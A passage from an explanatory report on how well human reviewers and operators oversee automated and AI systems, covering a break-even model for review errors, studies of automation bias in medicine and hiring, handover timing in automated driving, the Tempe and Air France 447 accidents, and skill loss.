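In other words, she has to remove more errors than she adds.

Suppose a reviewer checks the doses that pumps propose, correcting 60% of the wrong doses but changing 2% of the correct ones to wrong ones. If 5% of the proposed doses are wrong, 10,000 doses include 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 300 of them and misses 200, but also makes 190 of the 9,500 correct doses wrong. That leaves 390 errors, or 3.9%, compared with 5% without review.

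If the manufacturer improves the program until only 1% of its doses are wrong, the pumps make 100 errors in 10,000 doses. The nurse corrects 60 and misses 40, but she also spoils 198 of the 9,900 correct doses, so 238 errors remain, or about 2.4%. She is as good as before, but her review now more than doubles the error rate. Even if she caught every wrong dose, she would still leave 198 errors.

Review adds as many errors as it removes when p equals f/(d + f), which for this nurse is about 3.2%. For review to reduce errors, d must be more than 19 times f at an error rate of 5%, and more than 99 times f at 1%. This nurse's d is only 30 times her f. A colleague who overrides the pump only when a dose looks absurd might correct just 20% of the wrong doses but spoil only 0.1% of the correct ones. At an error rate of 1%, she would leave about 90 errors in 10,000 doses, compared with 100 without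 review. So a reviewer who rarely overrides an accurate system may be doing the right thing, and a low override rate doesn't prove inattention.

### Weighting errors by harm

So far every error counts the same, which is wrong for insulin, because an overdose is usually more dangerous than a few hours of high glucose. If a missed error does h times as much harm as a wrongful override, review reduces total harm when:

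h·p·d > (1 − p)·f

With the improved pump, the nurse corrects 60 errors and adds 198, so her review is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrongful override. That seems plausible for overdoses, so the hospital could reasonably keep her review even though it raises the number of errors.

The value of h depends on what the nurse is allowed to do. If she can only refuse or reduce a dose, most of her mistakes will be milder. If she can also increase it, a wrongful override may itself be an overdose, and h could be close to 1. Designers can therefore make review safer by limiting what an override can change, even if the nurse gets no better at spotting errors.

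The calculation covers harm from errors only. A hospital may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as accountability.

### Why the reviewer's error rates change

The model simplifies by treating each dose as either right or wrong, leaving out the time that checking takes, and assuming that correcting an error is a single step. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A nurse who notices 80% of wrong doses, acts on 90% of those and then picks the right dose 83% of the time has a d of about 60%. Better displays would help her notice wrong doses, but would not help when she spots one and enters another wrong dose.

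The least realistic assumption is that d and f stay fixed as p falls. The nurse's behaviour depends partly on how well the program works, but the example kept it the same when the program became five times more accurate. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

Automation bias is one reason for the change. It can lead a reviewer to accept wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Reviewers come to trust an accurate system and then examine its outputs less closely. This lowers d, but it usually lowers f too, because the nurse overrides the pump less often. If d fell to 30% and f to 0.5%, she would leave about 120 errors in 10,000 doses from the improved pump, far fewer than 238 but still more than the 100 the pump makes on its own. If she approved everything, the error rate would be the same as the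 pump's, and the hospital would be paying for a review that had no effect on errors.

Low vigilance is a different problem, since a nurse can lose concentration without trusting the pump. If she checks 50 doses a shift and 5% are wrong, she will see two or three errors per shift. If 0.1% are wrong, she will see about one every 20 shifts. It's hard to keep looking carefully for something that almost never appears. Over time, she may also lose some of her skill at setting doses.

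After seeing the pump give one alarming dose, the nurse might instead start to distrust it and override it more often, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Suppose she then corrected 70% of the wrong doses but spoiled 4% of the correct ones. She would catch more mistakes than before, but she and the improved pump together would leave 426 errors, a much worse result.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of AI outputs do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) sets out the case that explanations help because a physician who sees the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis can check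 it. But a reviewer can find an explanation convincing without learning whether the output is right.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), researchers showed physicians answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence intervals were very wide, so the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

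### Professionals who oversee biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The team used the results to train AI systems to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, while a "fair" version left them out.

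Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had the generic AI, some had the fair AI and some had none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Following every recommendation would have earned most of them significantly more than their own choices did. Those with an AI earned no more than those without. The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

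The advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair AI removed this gender bias but did not reduce bias by nationality. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which fits the low rate of agreement. But their resistance to the advice did not prevent the generic AI from shifting their choices in the direction of its bias.

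The experiment also shows a problem with applying the inequality. Suppose a manager rejects the generic AI's preferred man and hires a woman who turns out to be slower at sums. The manager has spoiled a correct output if an error means choosing the weaker performer, but may have corrected an error if it means disadvantaging someone because of their gender. Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can measure p, d or f. The professionals were unsure themselves, and in follow-up interviews they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

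The task was artificial and paid only a few euros, and professionals may take more care with real applicants. Still, the results are evidence against relying on individual reviewers to prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, drew the same conclusion and added that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. This is awkward for the Commission, because Article 14 relies on oversight to protect fundamental rights.

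Other researchers have found much greater compliance. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* (HRD) describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 US participants screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their decisions mirrored the racial bias of the recommendations, even when the bias was moderate. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a rate of compliance far above the Joint Research Centre's 55%. Because these results differ so much, a provider can't assume that a value of d from the literature applies to its own reviewers.

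### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers have tested doctors more directly by planting errors in AI advice and checking how many the doctors miss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One randomly assigned group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

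The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or quite large. The trial could not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, but it is a good example of engineering that improves oversight. However, if the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light may be green next to a wrong diagnosis, giving the physician another reason to accept it.

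An earlier trial measured how much wrong AI advice harmed diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

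The physicians given some flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice, so the harm in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large as the averages show. If the groups did equally well when the advice was good, the first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in roughly 62% of the flawed cases.

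The trial shows that physicians who have learned about automation bias remain vulnerable to it, so the awareness that Article 14 requires looks like weak protection. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure how much the course helped.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians who took part, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it.

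Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. This is some reassurance about automation bias in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. The notes would also have been similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

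### What the mammography figures imply

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives unusually clear figures for both of the reviewer's error rates. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

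Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced readers gave an incorrect rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion is an estimate of d, and the share they rated wrongly despite a correct suggestion is an estimate of f. The same method gives rough values of d and f for the 2025 trial in Pakistan. The last column below shows the break-even point, f/(d + f).

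| Reviewers | d | f | Review helps if the system's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in the worked example | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | about 62% | about 10% | 13% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |

The simulated system was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases. Only the very experienced radiologists would have lowered that error rate, and only to about 29%. The inexperienced readers would have raised it to about 38%.

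These figures are estimates from small experiments and should not be used to set a limit for a real product. A radiologist who chose a neighbouring category counts as wrong even if the patient's treatment would have been the same, which exaggerates f. Some of the physicians in Pakistan never consulted the advice, so not all of the physicians' correct answers were corrections. Still, an f of 2% looks optimistic, at least for difficult diagnoses. It may be realistic for simpler checks, such as spotting a dose ten times too high.

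### The difficulty of measuring review

A provider that relies on human reviewers needs data on how well they perform with its own system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check oversight. An auditor could use a checklist similar to ALTAI, which is cheap but could pass an arrangement that doesn't work. Researchers could instead study overseers as they monitor the system for a set period, recording whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and may not transfer to other settings, and they ask how often the studies should be repeated after updates or staff changes.

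Accurate systems make this testing harder. If 1% of the pump's doses are wrong, a test with 1,000 doses will contain about ten errors. If a nurse catches six of them, her true d could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The tester can plant extra errors to get a better estimate, as the researchers did in the trials with doctors, but a nurse who sees a wrong dose every few minutes will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night, so the test is likely to overestimate d. The most realistic approach would be to hide a few test errors in normal work over several months, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a patient.

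The same study would also have to record f, which is easy to forget because a spoiled output is harder to notice than a caught error and may look like ordinary professional judgement.

### When people and systems do better together

Some combinations of a person and an AI system outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The loss was 0.23 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

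The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same:

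| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird task, and more if they also replaced any of its correct answers with wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least 5% of the correct answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for telling when the AI has misjudged one.

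A reviewer who is less accurate than the system on average can still improve its results if she intervenes only when she knows something it doesn't, for example that the patient has just vomited his dinner. But the reviewers in these experiments were rarely able to be so selective. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and as AI improves, adding a person will tend to reduce accuracy on more tasks.

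An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, takes this argument further. It argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together, so physicians' oversight might make care worse. The meta-analysis supports this as a tendency, but the argument depends heavily on the AI being consistently better. A system that does better on average may still do worse for patients unlike those in its tests, and somebody has to notice when such a patient arrives.

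The pessimistic results may also reflect how researchers designed their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, participants could hardly learn in which cases the AI was reliable.

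Feedback appeared to matter most when paired with explanations. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although the interval included zero and the figure came from only 24 measurements. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. There is also some evidence against it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds with the algorithm. The same article cites successes, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

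If feedback does help, review should work better in jobs where people soon learn whether they were right. A nurse who changes an insulin dose can see the patient's glucose within hours. A radiologist may wait years to learn that a mammogram she called normal contained a cancer, and a recruiter almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, so long experience with a system won't necessarily make someone better at reviewing it.

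A provider can also make review more likely to help by choosing which outputs people check, as trials of AI in breast screening have done. Suppose the improved pump flags 1,000 of its 10,000 doses as uncertain, and these include 70 of its 100 errors. The original nurse, with her d of 60% and f of 2%, now reviews only the flagged doses. She corrects 42 errors and spoils about 19 correct doses, which leaves 77 errors in total, compared with 238 when she reviewed everything. The result improves because 7% of the doses she now sees are wrong, well above her break-even point, though her skill is the same. The other 30 wrong doses reach patients unreviewed, so the manufacturer would need to show that the flag doesn't miss the most dangerous ones.

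## Handing control to a human when the system fails

The fallback in the 2019 guidelines is to call for a human operator. When the system can't be paused, this becomes a handover, the transfer of control to a person during operation. A nurse reviewing a flagged dose can usually take a few minutes because the pump can wait, but if a car's sensors fail on a motorway, somebody has to steer it immediately. Whether a handover works depends on how much time is left and what the person can do in that time.

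### The time budget

A handover happens in steps. The system detects that it has reached its limit and alerts the person. The person notices the alert, works out what is going on, decides what to do and does it. The action also needs time to take effect, since a car doesn't stop the moment someone presses the brake. Handover can prevent the harm only if:

time from detection to harm > alert + awareness + decision + action

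Suppose an insulin pump's sensor fails at 3 a.m., and the pump stops dosing and sounds an alarm. If the wearer has three hours before the lack of insulin becomes dangerous, he can sleep through the alarm for an hour and still have time to inject himself. Now suppose the sensor had been reading too high before the pump detected the fault, so the pump had already given him too much insulin. He may have only half an hour to respond, and sleeping through the alarm for an hour could kill him. The later the system detects a fault, the less time the person has to respond, and if it never detects the fault, no handover begins.

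During a ten-second handover, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a test car whose longest-range radar reached 180 metres. A car at 130 km/h covers that distance in five seconds, so a ten-second handover would be too slow to avoid a stationary obstacle that such a radar has only just detected.

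### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These steer, accelerate and brake a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that such a system performs the driving task instead of the driver. Driver assistance, which is covered by separate UN rules, never replaces the driver.

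A driver who uses automated lane keeping may therefore be watching a film on the car's display when the system reaches its limit. The regulation calls the handover a transition demand. The system issues one for planned events, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, and for unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It also issues one after a technical failure, or when the driver leaves the seat or shows no sign of being awake.

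When the demand begins, the car must switch off whatever the driver was watching and give a warning. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The system keeps driving during this phase and must manage any situation, including further failures. The driver ends the phase by taking over the steering.

If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the car to a stop. The system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A car at 130 km/h travels about 520 metres if it drives for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², which is roughly the hardest braking the regulation normally allows in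 this manoeuvre. The demand for a motorway exit must therefore begin at least half a kilometre before it.

The UN regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, rather than rely on the driver. It defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. At 130 km/h, this includes any stationary obstacle within about 130 metres, a distance the car would cover in 3.6 seconds. This requirement is much stronger than footnote 39 of the guidelines, because the manufacturer has to show what the car does when the driver can't intervene in time.

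The ten seconds protect a driver who doesn't respond. They give less protection to a driver who responds after three seconds and does the wrong thing, because the system stops driving once the driver has properly taken over.

### How long people take to resume control

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph (113 km/h) when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds for drivers who were reading. Ten seconds was enough for most drivers, but the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over. Some may have been slow because they had no reason to hurry.

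*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took under three seconds on average to take back control. They responded sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they could hear or feel the alert, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

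These figures mostly measure when the driver first brakes or steers, and drivers can do that before they understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' speeds. Their placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds could easily move into the path of a car approaching quickly from behind.

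In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the takeover less well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control.

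The average time until the driver touches the wheel is therefore not enough on its own. Manufacturers should also report how long the slowest drivers took and how well they drove in the following minute. Most of these results come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so the times on real roads could be shorter or longer.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). One employee sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and video:

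| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself | Looks down, towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Software reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
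| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Self-driving system disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Under manual control | Brakes |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also designed the car to delay its emergency response by one second, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but the car did not alert her until the delay ended. By then, the car was less than four metres from the woman.

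The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That finding applies to a driver who was already watching the road, not one responding to an alert.

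Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. If the car had alerted the operator when its radar first detected the woman, and she had again needed three seconds, she would have had 2.6 seconds left before impact. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking, so she might just have managed it. But the software had classified the woman as a vehicle outside the car's path, and a car that sounded an alarm for every such object would sound it constantly. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to hand over control.

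Uber had removed other safeguards. It disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one.

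The company had good reason to doubt its remaining safeguard, the human operator. Supervisors rarely looked at in-car video, but between April 2017 and February 2018 the company's checks of the recordings identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Relying on one person to watch a usually competent machine for hours is a bad safety plan, even if that person has agreed not to use a phone.

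### Bainbridge's argument

An operator who notices a failure in time may still not know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating industrial processes can increase the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Her examples came mainly from factories and process plants, where a few people in a control room supervise automatic equipment.

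She argues that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to take over when the equipment fails, often because something unusual has happened, and therefore needs more skill than someone who runs the process on an ordinary day.

An operator who spends years watching automatic equipment gets little practice in controlling the process, and so loses both the physical skill and the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise automatic plants had usually run them by hand before. They relied on skills that their successors would never have the chance to learn.

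The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has to build the same picture while the problem gets worse. Automatic control can make this harder by compensating for a fault, which hides it from the operator until the system can no longer compensate, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

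A very reliable system may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. That training could reduce the savings for a company that bought the system to spend less on operators.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) starts from Bainbridge's paper but objects to safety engineers treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that people's ability to adapt is an asset, and that few of the usual solutions, including training, procedures and automation, would work without it. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, and it is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. People can adapt only to situations they understand, and Bainbridge worried that automation makes understanding less likely.

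### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with less automatic protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

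The captain was resting, so two copilots were flying the aircraft. The BEA's timeline gives these events, here counted from the moment the autopilot disconnected:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot at the controls says he has control and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
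| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot applies full thrust and continues to raise the nose |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning then stops |
| About 2:15 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot took control almost immediately, and the crew had more than four minutes, so this handover didn't fail for the same reason as the one in Tempe. But the useful time was much shorter. In its earlier note on the accident, the BEA treated the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning as a separate phase of the flight. During that phase, the crew mainly needed to keep the aircraft level and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Afterwards, they had to recognise and recover from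 a high-altitude stall, which was much harder.

The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and never diagnosed the stall. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had become too low for the system to treat as valid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. Nobody can know whether this persuaded him that he was making things worse, but it easily could have.

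Several details fit Bainbridge's argument. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. On long flights the autopilot normally does nearly all the flying between take-off and landing, although these numbers don't show how much he flew by hand. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that, according to the investigators, neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. AVweb's statement that they also had no training for questionable airspeeds is too broad, because the BEA lists a simulator exercise on that subject for all three pilots in the 2008–2009 training season.

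The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, also didn't identify the stall in the 2 minutes and 46 seconds after he returned. He hadn't seen how the emergency began, so his case supports Bainbridge's point about the operator's picture of the process more than her point about lost practice. The accident also had causes outside her argument, including the probes and the design of the warnings.

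### How far these accidents apply to current AI

The A330's autopilot followed fixed rules and disconnected when the measured speeds no longer agreed, so the crew at least knew they had to fly the aircraft. A system that learned its behaviour from data can produce a confident wrong answer without detecting a fault, and so issue no alert. The Tempe car is closer to this second case, because its software tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it recognised the danger.

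The Tempe car was also an experimental system from 2018. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September of that year identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. A car with automated lane keeping must continue to avoid collisions during a handover, whereas Uber's car held off braking when a crash was imminent.

Many current AI systems do not control moving machines. A program that helps a doctor read scans can stop working without creating an emergency, and an AI agent that writes software can often pause until someone answers its question. People have plenty of time to take over in these cases, unless the agent stops halfway through something like moving a customer database. Bainbridge's concern about practice still applies, because the doctor has to read the next scan without help.

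### Whether people lose their skills

The best-known recent evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

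The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

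This is consistent with skill loss but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it for the whole period, so anything else that changed during the winter could have affected the result. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

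Another reason for caution is that after the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in about 25% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved before they had it. The difference is small enough to be chance. But randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Skill loss could also explain it, if doctors had become less careful both with and without the AI.

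Three months also seems short for a doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to find a polyp. A change in attention is more plausible, since doctors who are used to the AI marking polyps may search the screen less actively when the AI is off. Either problem can lead to a missed adenoma, but a hospital would address lost skill and reduced attention differently.

Studies of pilots give more direct evidence about practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Because the study compared groups, differences between the pilots who choose each kind of flying could explain part of the gap in precision.

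Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that physical skill can fade less than judgement. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures, a task the Air France crew also faced.

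Bainbridge was probably right that people get worse at tasks they stop doing, though how much and how quickly varies a lot between tasks. The colonoscopy study suggests that using AI may have this effect, but other hospitals need to repeat the study with a comparison group that has no access to AI.

### Countermeasures

The obvious remedy for lost skill is practice without the system. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that would be too risky or costly. The results from pilots support this, but they don't show how much practice is enough. In the Polish centres, doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if the decline in detection was real, that much unassisted work didn't prevent it.

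A simulator lets people practise handling failures they may never meet at work. After the Air France accident, the BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and in recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. An exercise can cover only the failures its designers thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies as well as specific responses. An insulin pump manufacturer could offer similar practice by having wearers occasionally manage a day without automatic dosing while a clinic checks their glucose.

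Driver monitoring addresses attention instead of skill. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored the second operator and started monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time, and the NTSB concluded that these measures began to address the failures in oversight. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance for a month. They learned to respond quickly to attention reminders, so the car escalated its warnings less often. But they also spent more time on other activities, which suggests that they responded to the reminders and then went back to what they were doing. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it still can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

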